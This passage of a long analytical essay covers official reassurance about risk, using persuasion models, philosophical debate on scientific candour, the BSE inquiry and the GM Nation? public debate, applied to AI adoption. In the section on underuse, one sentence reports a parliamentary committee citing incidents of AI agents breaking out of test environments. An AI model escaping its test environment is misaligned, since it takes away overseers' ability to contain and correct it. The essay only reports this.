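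Crawford and Sobel found that when a speaker's interests partly align with the listener's, the speaker tells the truth vaguely, dividing the range of possibilities into bands and revealing only which band the answer falls in. An agency with a mild bias towards AI use might thus be credible when it rates a risk as "low" or "high", but not when it gives a precise figure.

The outcome changes if the agency can hide its test results but can't forge them, and people know it has tested everything. It will publish every pass, so people will treat silence as a fail and use exactly the 30 safe systems. But this assumes that the tests are good. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender that designs the tests and can also withhold the results. It finds that such a sender can still do as well as one bound by a rule, provided that the sender can always run at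 least one test and the audience has a response the sender dislikes, such as refusing to use the system. Letting an agency choose weak tests may therefore matter more than letting it withhold some results.

Many real agencies are only partly bound by the rules they announce. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an institution that follows its announced rule some of the time and otherwise sends whatever message its superiors want, while the audience can't tell which has happened. Suppose the AI agency is independent 80 per cent of the time, and ministers make it say "safe" the rest of the time. It can still get people to use 60 systems, but its official rule has to be stricter, passing two-sevenths of the unsafe systems instead of three-sevenths, to offset the false reassurances people know ministers are adding. When its independence falls to four-sevenths,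 or about 57 per cent, the official rule has to be completely honest. Below that, no rule is strict enough, and use drops from 60 systems to none. A government that pressured its safety agency slightly more each year might see no effect on public confidence for a long time and then lose all of it at once.

Suspicion can even benefit the audience. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state uses a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. The firm gains nothing from the report when the bank is fully independent. But if the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the head of state has to order a more informative report to persuade the firm, and the firm's expected profit rises by a third. This supports Poortinga and Pidgeon's view that sceptical citizens can be good for a society, although the firm benefits only because the head of state responds to its doubts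 with better information.

A government could also bind its agency a little by publishing how many systems the agency rejects. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) models an audience that sees only how often the sender uses each message, so the sender can cheat undetected as long as the totals stay the same. In the AI example, an agency that cares only about the number of systems in use gains nothing by swapping one system for another while the total is fixed, so the 60 per cent result still holds. But the paper also finds that this weak form of commitment fails completely in markets with adverse selection, where the sellers of the worst goods are the most eager to sell. An AI certification scheme might well face that problem.

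*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports laboratory experiments on cheap talk, disclosure of hard evidence and persuasion under a binding rule. Subjects responded to commitment in the main ways these models predict, but some senders paid too little attention to how far they were committed. Those senders revealed more than predicted when the audience could verify their information and less when it could not.

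### What the model leaves out

The prediction that empty reassurance achieves nothing depends on everyone seeing through it, but some people believe whatever they are told. If the agency says "safe" about everything, these credulous people will use all 100 systems, 70 of them unsafe, while everyone else uses none. The average percentage of systems used then equals the percentage of people who are credulous, so if that is more than 30 per cent, empty promotion produces more use than complete honesty does. All of the harm falls on the people who trusted the agency. This is the model's most serious limit, because it means that self-interest may not keep a government honest.

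The model also covers only one round. An agency that will need people to believe it next year has a reason to be honest this year, even if no law requires it. But that incentive is weak when the harm takes years to appear, as it did with BSE ("mad cow disease"). In the model, people can also respond to a worthless assurance by refusing to use the system. The agency's loss of credibility would not protect people who are subject to a system they did not choose.

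### The harm of underuse

Governments can reply that excessive caution also harms people. Patients who refuse a good diagnostic tool may die of a disease it would have caught, and nobody will trace their deaths to the refusal. In the model, silence leaves 30 safe systems unused. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee linked adoption to trust, as the national strategies do, and said that AI will not spread through Britain's economy and society "if AI is not trusted".

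The harm is real, but it is a reason to tell people which systems are safe. In the model, honest reports already bring every safe system into use, so promotion can add only unsafe ones. This holds even if the public starts out far too pessimistic. Suppose 80 of the 100 systems are safe but people think only 30 are. Honest reports, if people believe them, raise use from zero to 80. The partly honest rule raises it to about 89, and the extra nine or so are all unsafe. The committee did not ask for a campaign. It blamed recent incidents for damaging trust, including cases where AI agents broke out of test environments, and it identified gaps in British policy, including on independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous AI.

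People may refuse to believe an honest report. Exaggeration is a poor remedy, since people who doubt an agency's truthful account are unlikely to be persuaded by a less accurate one.

Officials might instead think that people are demanding too high a chance of success. Perhaps the benefits of a safe system are so large that a 30 per cent chance of getting one is worth taking, while the public wants at least 50 per cent. That is a disagreement about how much risk to accept, and a minister can openly argue for accepting more. If the agency inflates the odds, it makes the decision for people while appearing to leave it to them.

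A better argument is that people apply bad news too widely, for example by losing trust in reliable scan-reading software because a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice. The model is compatible with such low functional specificity. But an agency can reduce the damage by naming the product, describing the fault and saying which other products do not share it. General reassurance about AI gives people none of this information and encourages them to keep treating all AI systems as one thing.

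### The fear of panic

Officials sometimes withhold bad news because they fear people will panic. If the panic would hurt more people than the danger itself, falsely reassuring the public might be the lesser evil.

Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that mass panic is rare. People caught in fires, floods and earthquakes more often look for information, stay with their families and help strangers. Experts have also misjudged how people would take bad news in medicine. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90 per cent of American doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some of the doctors feared that patients would kill themselves, a fear Moore calls unsubstantiated. Because they withheld the diagnosis, they couldn't find out how those patients would have reacted to it.

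Candour about risk can include facts that reassure people. In the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham told MPs that three days earlier attackers had used AI tools against the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He called the incident serious, but also said that regular payments were continuing, that the department had taken services offline as a precaution, and that there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data. A claimant who heard this had less reason to worry than one who found the website down and got no explanation.

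A bank run is a harder case because it can happen without panic. Each depositor who hears that the bank is weak acts sensibly by withdrawing money, and together they bring it down. A government can create a similar danger through candour if it describes a flaw in widely used software before anyone has fixed it, because attackers will know where to look. This is a good reason to delay and to withhold details, but not to deny that there is a problem. A minister can protect the details without misleading anyone by saying that officials have found a serious flaw and will describe it once engineers have fixed it.

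### When openness misleads

In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. His argument, which is more careful than that conclusion sounds, concerns how non-experts learn from experts.

John argues that non-experts who accept a scientific claim assume both that claims meeting scientific standards deserve acceptance and that scientific institutions work well enough for their claims to meet those standards. Most people who reject climate science accept the standards but doubt the institutions, and John thinks many people judge institutions by a false picture of how good science is done. For example, they may think good scientists are never dogmatic, even though a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until the evidence comes in. If they see how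 scientists really work, they may wrongly conclude that something is amiss.

John uses "climategate" as an example of openness lowering deserved trust among readers with the wrong picture of science. In 2009 someone made public a cache of emails in which climate scientists discussed a "trick" with temperature data and keeping rival papers out of a major report. Moore writes that on closer inspection the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud.

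According to Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, John makes a similar case about uncertainty. He accepts that honesty should be the default, but argues that audiences can mistake an admission of uncertainty for incompetence. Experts may then do better to "well-lead" their listeners, which means saying something inaccurate that brings them to a true belief. His example is a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, because the townsfolk will not come out for a single wolf. The townsfolk then correctly believe that the sheep are in danger.

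How often audiences react as John fears is an empirical question. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* describes the evidence on uncertainty and trust as somewhat conflicting, while Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. But the problem could easily arise with AI. A company that publishes every near miss may look more dangerous than a careless rival that records none, and a public that doesn't know the rival keeps no records would punish the more careful company.

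Moore agrees that John has found a real problem but does not accept that well-leading solves it. Experts can't admit to the practice without defeating it, so it always depends on some deception, and if the audience finds out, the experts are worse off than if they had been open. Well-leading also works only on people who already trust the experts. Climategate began with people who did not trust them, and John has little to offer those people.

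Moore's alternative starts from the fact that people seldom judge experts on their own. They rely on go-betweens such as MPs, journalists, campaign groups and panels of randomly chosen citizens, who have time to learn what good practice looks like. Climategate led to eight investigations, including one by a House of Commons committee, so people who could not interpret the emails could still learn what the investigators concluded about them. During the AIDS epidemic, activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and Moore thinks such criticism can improve the science. On this view, distrust is useful because it prompts people to build safeguards that make experts more reliable.

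Investors can judge a fund manager by yearly returns, but Moore points out that people cannot judge experts on sea-level rise only by their results, because the forecasts are meant to let people act before the outcome is known. The same is true of warnings about AI systems that do not exist yet.

Figdor objects that John overlooks competition. Scientific institutions now compete for attention with broadcasters, companies and social media, and people choose which of them to believe. Openness is one way for an institution to earn their trust, and news organisations that people never automatically deferred to have long worked to show where their information comes from. Figdor also thinks that the shepherd wrongs the townsfolk by treating their beliefs as things to manipulate, even in a good cause. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, likewise rejects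 John's position, and *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* argues that when experts invite people to depend on them, they take on moral duties towards those people.

Another philosophical paper, Hyde's *Lying increases trust in science*, describes a "transparency paradox", in which trust requires openness but openness reduces trust. Hyde's explanation is that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. He proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that ordinary failings no longer shock them. But calibrated trust ought to fall when the news is bad, so a government should worry only about the part of the fall that comes from misunderstanding.

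Even if John is right about climate scientists, his argument gives little help to a government that wants people to adopt AI. Well-leading requires the speaker to know the truth they are leading the audience towards, and nobody knows the truth about the most serious risks of AI. John also says that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking", which Figdor explains as asserting claims that are not well established in order to achieve something other than true belief. A minister who declares AI safe before that is well established, so that more businesses will use it, is engaging in wishful speaking.

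## What did the BSE inquiry find about official reassurance?

For years British ministers and officials assured people that beef was safe, although nobody yet knew whether bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) could infect humans. It could, and the human illness linked to it, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), destroys the brain and has no cure. In December 1997 the government announced a public inquiry into how BSE had emerged and how officials had responded up to 20 March 1996, the day ministers told Parliament of the probable link. The members of the BSE Inquiry (2000) were the judge Lord Phillips of Worth Matravers, the former civil servant June Bridgeman and the geneticist Malcolm Ferguson-Smith. Their terms of reference required them to take account of what people knew at the time.

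### From the first cases to the Southwood report

In December 1986, government vets confirmed the first cases of BSE, a cattle disease that leaves the brain full of microscopic holes. It looked like scrapie, which sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign that people could catch it. In a confidential note that month, Raymond Bradley, who ran pathology at the government's veterinary laboratory, warned that the discovery could badly damage cattle exports and might also matter for human health.

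For the first half of 1987, the State Veterinary Service restricted what its staff could make public about BSE. The inquiry later concluded that this had made it harder to find out how far the disease had spread. Farm vets are unlikely to report a disease they have never heard of, so the secrecy also deprived officials of information.

By the end of 1987 government epidemiologists had traced BSE to cattle feed that contained the ground-up remains of other animals. The agriculture minister Nick Brown told Parliament that ministers knew from 24 February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a possible link with human health (Hansard, 2001). They did not tell the public. Farmers could still legally sell visibly ill cattle for people to eat.

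That summer ministers banned the feed and ordered the destruction of cattle with symptoms. They had also asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a small working party on the disease. In its report, published in February 1989, the working party called the risk to humans remote and thought it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health. But it added that if this assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

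The two halves of that judgement belong together, because someone who hears only that the risk is remote has no reason to accept expense or inconvenience to reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 1 in 100 chance that BSE could infect people, and that if it could, 100,000 of them would die. The risk is remote, but the expected number of deaths is 1,000, which would justify a good deal of expense and inconvenience.

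Southwood's estimate was also provisional, because it relied heavily on the comparison with scrapie and nobody had watched the new disease for long enough to know whether the comparison held. The inquiry found that officials and ministers cited the report for years as if it had established scientifically that the risk was remote.

Cattle can carry BSE for years before they show symptoms, so infected animals that looked healthy were still entering the food supply. Southwood's working party advised keeping certain offal out of baby food but did not extend the advice to everyone else. In November 1989 the government banned the brain, spinal cord and several other cattle organs from all human food. This ban was the main protection for people who ate beef, but the inquiry thought the government had presented it in terms that played down its importance to public health.

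### The reassurances of 1990 and after

In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat in Bristol had died of a disease like BSE. Scrapie was not known to infect cats, so the news weakened the comparison between BSE and scrapie on which Southwood's estimate depended. Newspapers covered the story, and some education authorities took beef off school menus.

On 16 May the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter Cordelia a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said the same day that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could eat British beef safely.

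The burger was good evidence that Gummer believed what he was saying, since few parents would give their child food they thought was dangerous, but it was no evidence that he was right. In O'Neill's terms, it was evidence of his honesty but not of his competence or reliability. Eating something in public can help show that it isn't immediately poisonous, but diseases like BSE take years to produce symptoms. Burgers were also an odd choice because they could contain scraps that machines had stripped from the spine, where pieces of spinal cord might remain.

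The official statements had a similar weakness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the government routinely told people that there was "no evidence that BSE can be transmitted to humans". This was literally accurate for most of the period. But suppose BSE could infect people and took about ten years to make them ill. In 1990, four years after vets had identified the disease, there would probably have been no human cases, just as there would have been none if BSE could not infect people. The absence of cases therefore gave people almost no reason to prefer one theory over the other.

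The government withheld less from the public at this stage than the word "cover-up" suggests. The BSE Inquiry found that it had not concealed the growing scientific knowledge that threw doubt on the comparison with scrapie. It announced the death of the cat in Bristol, for instance. But it did not tell people that anyone's view of the likelihood of human infection had changed, and the official conclusion remained the same as in 1989. Most people can't work out what a cat's death implies about the safety of beef, so they depend on experts to tell them.

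The public's trust lacked what Lee and See call temporal specificity, meaning it couldn't adjust as the evidence changed. The scientists and officials who could have told the public about the reappraisal did not, and the assurances gave people a reason to think it hadn't happened.

The cattle epidemic peaked in 1992, with more than 36,000 confirmed cases that year. In 1995 inspectors visiting slaughterhouses found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat. That December the government banned the mechanical recovery of meat from cattle spines. The same month, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told a television interviewer that there was no conceivable risk from eating beef.

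On 20 March 1996, Dorrell told the House of Commons that ten young people had contracted a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The government's scientific advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. Ministers had not withheld this finding. The inquiry concluded that scientists had identified the new disease, and its probable link with BSE, as early as anyone could reasonably expect.

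### An approach whose object was sedation

The BSE Inquiry found no conspiracy behind the official reassurance. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) describes a government that wanted to act in the best interests of human and animal health, and that sought and followed the advice of independent scientists. Most of those dealing with BSE sincerely believed that the danger to people was remote, if there was any at all, and the summary's account of what went wrong starts from that belief.

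According to the report, as The Independent quoted it on publication, officials also "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude". They therefore saw each new piece of data as a communication problem. They feared that it would cause disproportionate alarm, and that newspapers and dissident scientists would use it to argue that BSE endangered humans. So they followed what the inquiry called "an approach whose object was sedation".

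Unlike the persuaders in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the officials who handled BSE were overconfident themselves. They thought they were helping the public towards a true belief, much as John's shepherd does when he shouts about a pack of wolves. But the shepherd had seen a wolf, whereas nobody in Whitehall knew whether BSE could infect people.

Once officials had decided that the risk was remote, it was hard to change their minds. They saw public worry about beef as the over-reaction they were trying to prevent, and worried scientists as dissidents whom the newspapers might exploit. According to Brown's summary of the inquiry's findings in Hansard, the official line did not recognise that any other view might be valid, and people tended to treat dissenting scientists with derision. When a government dismisses disagreement as alarmism, it loses one way of finding out that it is wrong.

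The officials also never tested their low opinion of the public because, like the American doctors who would not tell patients they had cancer, they withheld the information they feared people would react badly to. Given a frank account in 1990, people might have given up beef altogether. They might equally have kept eating steak, avoided cheap mince and asked harder questions about slaughterhouses, which would have been close to the right response.

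### How "safe" lost its conditions

When Acheson or a minister said that beef was safe, this could mean that BSE could not infect people, or that it perhaps could but the government had removed the dangerous parts of the animal from the food supply. The scientific advice supported something like the second meaning, which depended on slaughterhouses removing those parts properly.

The BSE Inquiry found that some public statements failed to explain that beef was safe only if people properly observed the precautions, so they conveyed "not merely that beef was safe but that BSE was not transmissible". The inquiry called this impression a significant factor in the sense of betrayal that followed.

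The missing condition mattered a great deal when Dorrell made his announcement in March 1996. People who had heard the first meaning learned that the government had been wrong about the only thing it had told them. People who had heard the second could have fitted the announcement into what they already knew, because the patients had probably caught the disease before the offal ban, and the ban existed because such infection was possible. They would still have been frightened about the beef they had eaten in the 1980s, and might have asked whether the ban was working.

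Leaving out the condition also affected how the precautions were carried out. Removing the spinal cord from a carcass takes time, and the meat looks the same whether or not it was done thoroughly. Workers and inspectors take care over it if they believe that lives may depend on it. The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not told the people "whose job it was to implement and enforce the precautionary measures" that there was a possible risk to humans. It also found that many people's belief that BSE did not threaten human life had affected how rigorously they carried out the measures.

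Official reassurance could weaken the safeguards it depended on. Government scientists advised that beef was safe on the assumption that slaughterhouses were obeying the rules, and ministers relied on that advice when they told the country that beef was safe. People in the slaughterhouses who heard this had less reason to obey the rules strictly. Brown told MPs that officials had not always given advisers a complete picture of enforcement "on the ground", so on certain occasions their advice did not reflect facts the government knew.

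No one can say how much of the poor enforcement came from the reassurance. The inquiry also blamed officials for not working out rigorously how policies would operate in practice. According to Brown, Phillips said explicitly that the political desire for a "culture of deregulation" had made the failures worse. An inspector might neglect a carcass because he believed the minister, or because he had too many to inspect. The slackness the inquiry described came partly from officials' own beliefs, which they would have held even if they had never made a public statement.

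Claims about AI can easily be ambiguous in the same way. A developer may judge that a model is safe to release because filters block dangerous requests and staff watch for misuse. If a minister shortens this to "the model is safe", users will not know that their safety depends on the filters, and a manager looking for savings may wonder why the company pays for them. Kendall's hope that people will "have the confidence this technology is safe" has the same form as the assurances about beef, and does not mention any system, use or precaution.

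### What the inquiry concluded

The government published the BSE Inquiry's report on 26 October 2000. People who cite its main findings on communication often mention only the one that suits them. The inquiry concluded that "The Government did not lie to the public about BSE", but also that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake" and that, when the government announced the probable link with the human disease, "the public felt that they had been betrayed".

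The inquiry found that the government did not lie about BSE, because ministers believed the risk was remote, but that it did mislead people by leaving things out. This distinction did not satisfy everyone. In the Commons debate of February 2001, the MP Paul Tyler said the report showed that ministers had given Parliament "misleading and inadequate" answers since at least 1992. He did not know whether they had done so intentionally, and said that farmers and victims' families felt bitterly betrayed.

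Politicians also described the overall verdict differently from the inquiry. Brown told MPs that the report documented "institutional and political failure up to the highest levels". The inquiry had written that most of those responsible for responding to BSE "emerge with credit", despite a number of shortcomings. Brown belonged to a Labour government and was describing its Conservative predecessors' conduct. But when the MP Ian Gibson suggested that senior civil servants had pressured scientists to suppress data, Brown replied that this had no basis in Phillips's findings.

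By Brown's account, the inquiry thought ministers made a mistake by going beyond their officials' advice when they gave assurances about beef. It declined to blame any one person for the tragedy. When the report was published, John Major, prime minister from 1990 to 1997, told the Commons that "All of us must accept our responsibilities and shortcomings", as The Independent reported. The Conservative agriculture spokesman, Tim Yeo, accepted the criticisms and apologised.

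### What it recommended

The inquiry's advice on communication follows from its diagnosis. It argued that a government needs trust to be credible, and that "trust can only be generated by openness", which includes admitting uncertainty. It said governments should not play down a precaution on the grounds that the risk is unproven, and should trust the public to respond rationally to information. It also said advisory committees should publish their reasoning as well as their conclusions. The inquiry singled out the public's trust in chief medical officers as precious and said ministers should not put it at risk, presumably with the events of 1990 in mind.

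After the report came out, Phillips continued to argue for open communication with the public. In a Royal Society lecture, summarised in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001), he listed it alongside better surveillance of animal diseases and stronger veterinary epidemiology. It makes sense to group these together, since the 1987 restrictions on sharing information had hampered surveillance.

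The inquiry's claim that only openness can generate trust is too strong as a statement of fact. The public would not have felt betrayed in 1996 if the reassurances had failed to convince anyone. They evidently convinced many people for several years, but they could not generate trust that responded to the evidence. The claim is more plausible if it is about trust that lasts once people find out what officials knew.

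The government responded favourably to all of the inquiry's recommendations, which the minister counted as 167. In February 2001 Brown promised to publish the scientific advice behind his decisions. By then the government had opened its scientific advisory committees to more scrutiny, appointed some of their members to represent consumers, and set up the Food Standards Agency as an independent body. Its full response followed on 28 September and included a chapter on openness, risk and uncertainty, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard.

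MPs immediately found gaps in these promises. Robert Maclennan pointed out that Brown would not be minister for ever, and argued that only a legal duty would oblige his successors to publish. Brown would not speak for other ministers' departments. David Heath asked why the government had resisted amendments to its Freedom of Information Bill that would have created a legal right to see the factual advice given to ministers. Brown replied that the government thought scientific advice should be public, but that ministers were entitled to consider policy advice in private.

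That distinction is reasonable, but applying it would not have revealed everything that went wrong with BSE. Whether to mention the precautions when telling people that beef was safe was a decision about presentation, which officials would have discussed in the kind of advice that stays private. Just Food reported later in 2001 that Ferguson-Smith thought the government had been too slow to carry out some of the recommendations, such as those on how it appoints expert advisers. He blamed the secrecy over BSE for public mistrust, and said that people would not believe a government unless it was open and trusted them.

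### How much of this is hindsight?

The BSE inquiry examined one disaster, so it can't show how often official reassurance is a mistake. It judged the campaign of reassurance in hindsight, in a sentence that begins "It is now clear". If BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, nobody would have called Gummer's burger a scandal, and there would have been no inquiry. Governments issue many reassurances that turn out to be right, and these do not lead to judicial inquiries lasting almost three years.

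Several of the criticisms are fair because an official could have seen the fault at the time, without knowing about the ten patients or predicting vCJD. Anyone drafting a statement in 1990 could have added a sentence saying that beef was safe because of the offal ban, and that the ban had to be strictly observed. Anyone who had read Southwood's report knew that he had called his own estimate uncertain and the consequences of error extremely serious. An official whose scientific colleagues had become less sure of the comparison with scrapie could have passed that on.

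Other criticisms are harder to separate from the outcome. The criticism that the government worried too much about alarm assumes that more alarm would have done less harm than the reassurance did. In 1990 a frank statement might have ruined thousands of farmers over a risk that most experts thought remote. If the experts had been right, the harm to farmers might have led to an inquiry instead. It would then have been hard to conclude, as the BSE inquiry did, that officials trusted the public too little, because the public would have overreacted.

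The strongest criticism may be about planning rather than communication. Brown told MPs that no one had made contingency plans in case a link with human disease emerged. Southwood's 1989 warning called for such plans whatever the odds. When bad news arrives, a department that has prepared for it can say more than that its earlier statements were mistaken.

### The ministry's two duties

The most common explanation of the BSE affair is a conflict of interest. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible both for supporting farmers and for protecting the people who ate their products. According to this explanation, the ministry reassured the public in order to sell beef.

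The BSE Inquiry rejected the accusation that the ministry had a policy of favouring farmers at consumers' expense. The record gives this finding some support. The ministry introduced the feed ban, the slaughter of sick cattle and the offal ban before anyone had proved that BSE could harm people, and all three measures cost the industry money.

A conflict of interest can influence officials even if nobody makes it policy. Officials could err by causing needless alarm, which would hurt farmers at once, or by failing to warn people, which would hurt consumers years later, if at all. The inquiry found that the government was preoccupied with avoiding the first error. Officials who dealt with farmers every week may have found that error easier to imagine. Bradley's note of December 1986, written only weeks after the disease was identified, had raised exports and human health together.

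But the double duty can't be the whole explanation, because people without it gave the same assurances. Acheson was a doctor in the Department of Health, and Dorrell ran that department when he dismissed the risk in 1995. Neither had any responsibility for farming. The wish to avoid a scare and too much confidence in the original estimate would have been enough to produce the assurances, whichever department gave them. Separating the regulator from the industry's sponsor removes one pressure to reassure but leaves those two causes in place.

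### Did reassurance cause trust to fall?

Almost everyone involved believed that public confidence had fallen. The inquiry described confidence in the government's statements about risk as "a further casualty of BSE". Liability Risk and Insurance's *Significant loss of public confidence* quotes Brown acknowledging that confidence in food safety arrangements had fallen significantly. The inquiry and Brown were well placed to judge, but both were making assertions, and the inquiry's key conclusions include no survey figures to support them.

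The surveys that do exist are not much help. The British Social Attitudes survey has regularly asked people how far they trust governments of any party to put the nation's needs above the party's interests. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" fell from 33 per cent in 1991 to 24 per cent in 1994, and was 22 per cent in 1996, when interviewers asked after Dorrell's announcement. A year later, under a new government, it was back to 33 per cent. Most of the fall came before the public knew of any link, in a period that included a currency crisis and a series of political scandals. The later drop of two points could be chance.

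This question is about governments in general, so it matters whether BSE damaged trust only on food. A 2002 University of East Anglia survey weakly suggests that the damage was not limited to food. The share of people who trusted the government to tell the truth was almost the same on GM food as on climate change. If people had concluded that the government lied about food in particular, they should have trusted it less on GM food. BSE might have lowered trust on every subject equally, but nobody can tell without answers to the same questions from before 1996.

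Beef sales are also an unclear guide to public trust. They fell sharply in the spring of 1996 and later recovered most of the loss. People may have come to believe the new assurances, or they may have decided that the worst danger came from meat they had eaten years ago.

BSE is often blamed for a later fall in vaccination. After 1998, when a now-discredited paper linked the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella to autism, the government told parents that the vaccine was safe. This time the evidence was strong and the assurance was right, yet uptake among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04. Commentators suggested that parents remembered being told that beef was safe. Some surely did, though the newspapers' enthusiasm for the autism story could explain the fall on its own. If the suggestion is right, the government's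 assurances about beef harmed children who would otherwise have been vaccinated.

Even if trust clearly fell after March 1996, the cause would be uncertain. People learned on the same day that they might have eaten something fatal and that the government had told them otherwise. A candid government would also have had to announce ten cases of the new disease, and would probably have lost some trust for failing to prevent them. The historical record can't show how trust would have changed if ministers had been frank about the uncertainty, but experiments can make that comparison by giving some people a reassuring message and others a candid one, then giving both groups the same bad news.

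### A death toll far below the worst forecasts

When the inquiry signed its report, just over 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying of vCJD. By February 2001, 86 people had died and eight more were known to be ill. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain, with the most recent recorded death in 2016.

In October 2000, The Independent reported that the government's compensation scheme could extend to as many as 134,000 people, the most that scientists estimated might contract the disease over the next 30 years. The actual toll is about one 750th of that, but it may not be final. Researchers who examined more than 32,000 stored appendixes found signs of infection in 16, or about one person in 2,000. Some carriers could still fall ill, though most may never do so.

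A defender of the reassurances could say that the officials were nearly right. Britain had about 58 million people in the 1990s, so 178 deaths amount to about three in a million. Many ordinary foods and journeys carry a greater risk, and someone who ignored the affair and kept eating beef was very unlikely to come to harm.

This defence combines two separate claims. Southwood and the officials thought BSE was unlikely to infect people at all, and it did. The disease then killed hundreds rather than tens of thousands, but that depended on how easily it passed from cattle to humans. Nobody knew this in 1990 or even in 2000, so the officials could not have been relying on it. Precautions such as the offal ban may also have reduced the number of deaths. If so, the low toll is an argument for the ban, which the reassurances had made seem unimportant.

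The low toll weakens one version of the lesson, that reassurance is always dangerous and the gravest warning is always the responsible one. The figure of 134,000 was much further from the truth than a careful statement of the official view in 1990 would have been. But it was an upper limit, and the people who published it said so. When MPs asked Brown in February 2001 how many victims there would be, he said he was satisfied with the protections then in place, that scientists did not know how many people already carried the disease, and that he could not give a forecast.

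## What did the GM Nation? debate show about asking the public?

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, called *GM Nation?*, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. More than half of those who filled in its questionnaire said they never wanted GM crops in the country. In a representative survey taken immediately afterwards, about a third of people opposed GM food.

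### From the deficit model to dialogue

For decades many scientists and officials assumed that people opposed a technology because they lacked information about it, a view critics call the deficit model. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, traces its first explicit statements to arguments over nuclear power in the 1970s, when experts began to distinguish the "real" risk, which they understood, from the "perceived" risk, which the public got wrong. In the 1990s, Eurobarometer surveys found that more than 30 per cent of Europeans appeared to believe that only GM tomatoes contain genes, so ignorance seemed to explain opposition to GM food as well.

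Brian Wynne, a social scientist at Lancaster University, accepts that most people know little about genetics, but denies that this explains their opposition to GM. In the debate over nuclear power, experts calculated the risk of dying from the radiation that power stations routinely release. Objectors were also thinking about waste, uranium mining and nuclear weapons, so they could accept the experts' figure and still object.

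The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, which Wynne advised, made a similar argument in its report *Science and Society* (2000). Its opening paragraph, quoted in Down To Earth's *Demystifying science*, says that BSE had "rocked" public confidence in scientific advice to government. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, told the Lords a year later that the committee had found a "crisis of trust" alongside a healthy public appetite for popular science (Hansard 2001). It had also argued that people who seem to reject science may really be objecting when experts treat an issue as purely scientific and so leave out other legitimate concerns. The committee wanted scientists to listen to the public as well as inform it.

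GM crops were an obvious subject to try this on. Shops had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, unlabelled GM soya had arrived from North America, and campaigners were destroying crops at the government's trial sites. In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body with members from several sides of the argument, said that policy should "expose, respect and embrace" differences of view. It proposed a public debate (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*). Margaret Beckett, the Secretary of State for the environment and farming, agreed in 2002 and promised to listen to what people said.

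Some people thought the new approach was a mistake. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003) records a seminar held three weeks before the debate opened. The researcher Bill Durodié argued there that public dialogue downgrades expertise, patronises the public and lets the authorities deflect blame for their decisions. Jenkin himself warned that Galileo and Darwin had both worked despite public hostility, and said his committee had never meant that scientists should need public approval in advance.

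### How the debate worked

A board independent of ministers ran the debate. The academic Malcolm Grant chaired the board, and its members held views from across the spectrum on GM farming. At the same time, a panel of scientists reviewed the research on GM crops, and the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit studied their costs and benefits.

The board wanted the public to decide what the debate was about. In November 2002 it convened nine workshops of 16 to 20 people each, and for eight of them it chose people who were not already involved in the issue. The concerns raised in the workshops inspired the questions on the debate's feedback form. On the form, people said whether they agreed with 13 statements and could then answer two questions in their own words.

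The public phase lasted six weeks in June and July 2003. There were six large national events, about 40 meetings hosted mainly by councils and other big organisations, and hundreds more that local groups set up. A press report reproduced in GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict* put the total at 675 meetings and 20,000 people. Both figures are approximate because the organisers never heard about many of the local meetings. The organisers sent out about 70,000 feedback forms and received 36,557 completed ones.

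The board knew that people who give up an evening to discuss GM crops may not be typical. To check, it recruited 77 people who had not volunteered for the debate and put them into ten "narrow-but-deep" discussion groups. They were chosen to reflect the mix of the population. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings its members researched the subject however they liked and kept diaries of what they found. They filled in the feedback form at the start and again at the second meeting, so the board could see how their views had changed.

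### What the volunteers said, and how typical they were

The board's analysis of the forms, reprinted in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), shows strong opposition. Fifty-four per cent of respondents said it would never be acceptable to grow GM crops in Britain, while 2 per cent said it would be acceptable under any circumstances. Another 18 per cent would accept GM crops only if there was no risk of contaminating other crops, and 13 per cent wanted more research first. Eight per cent were happy to eat GM food.

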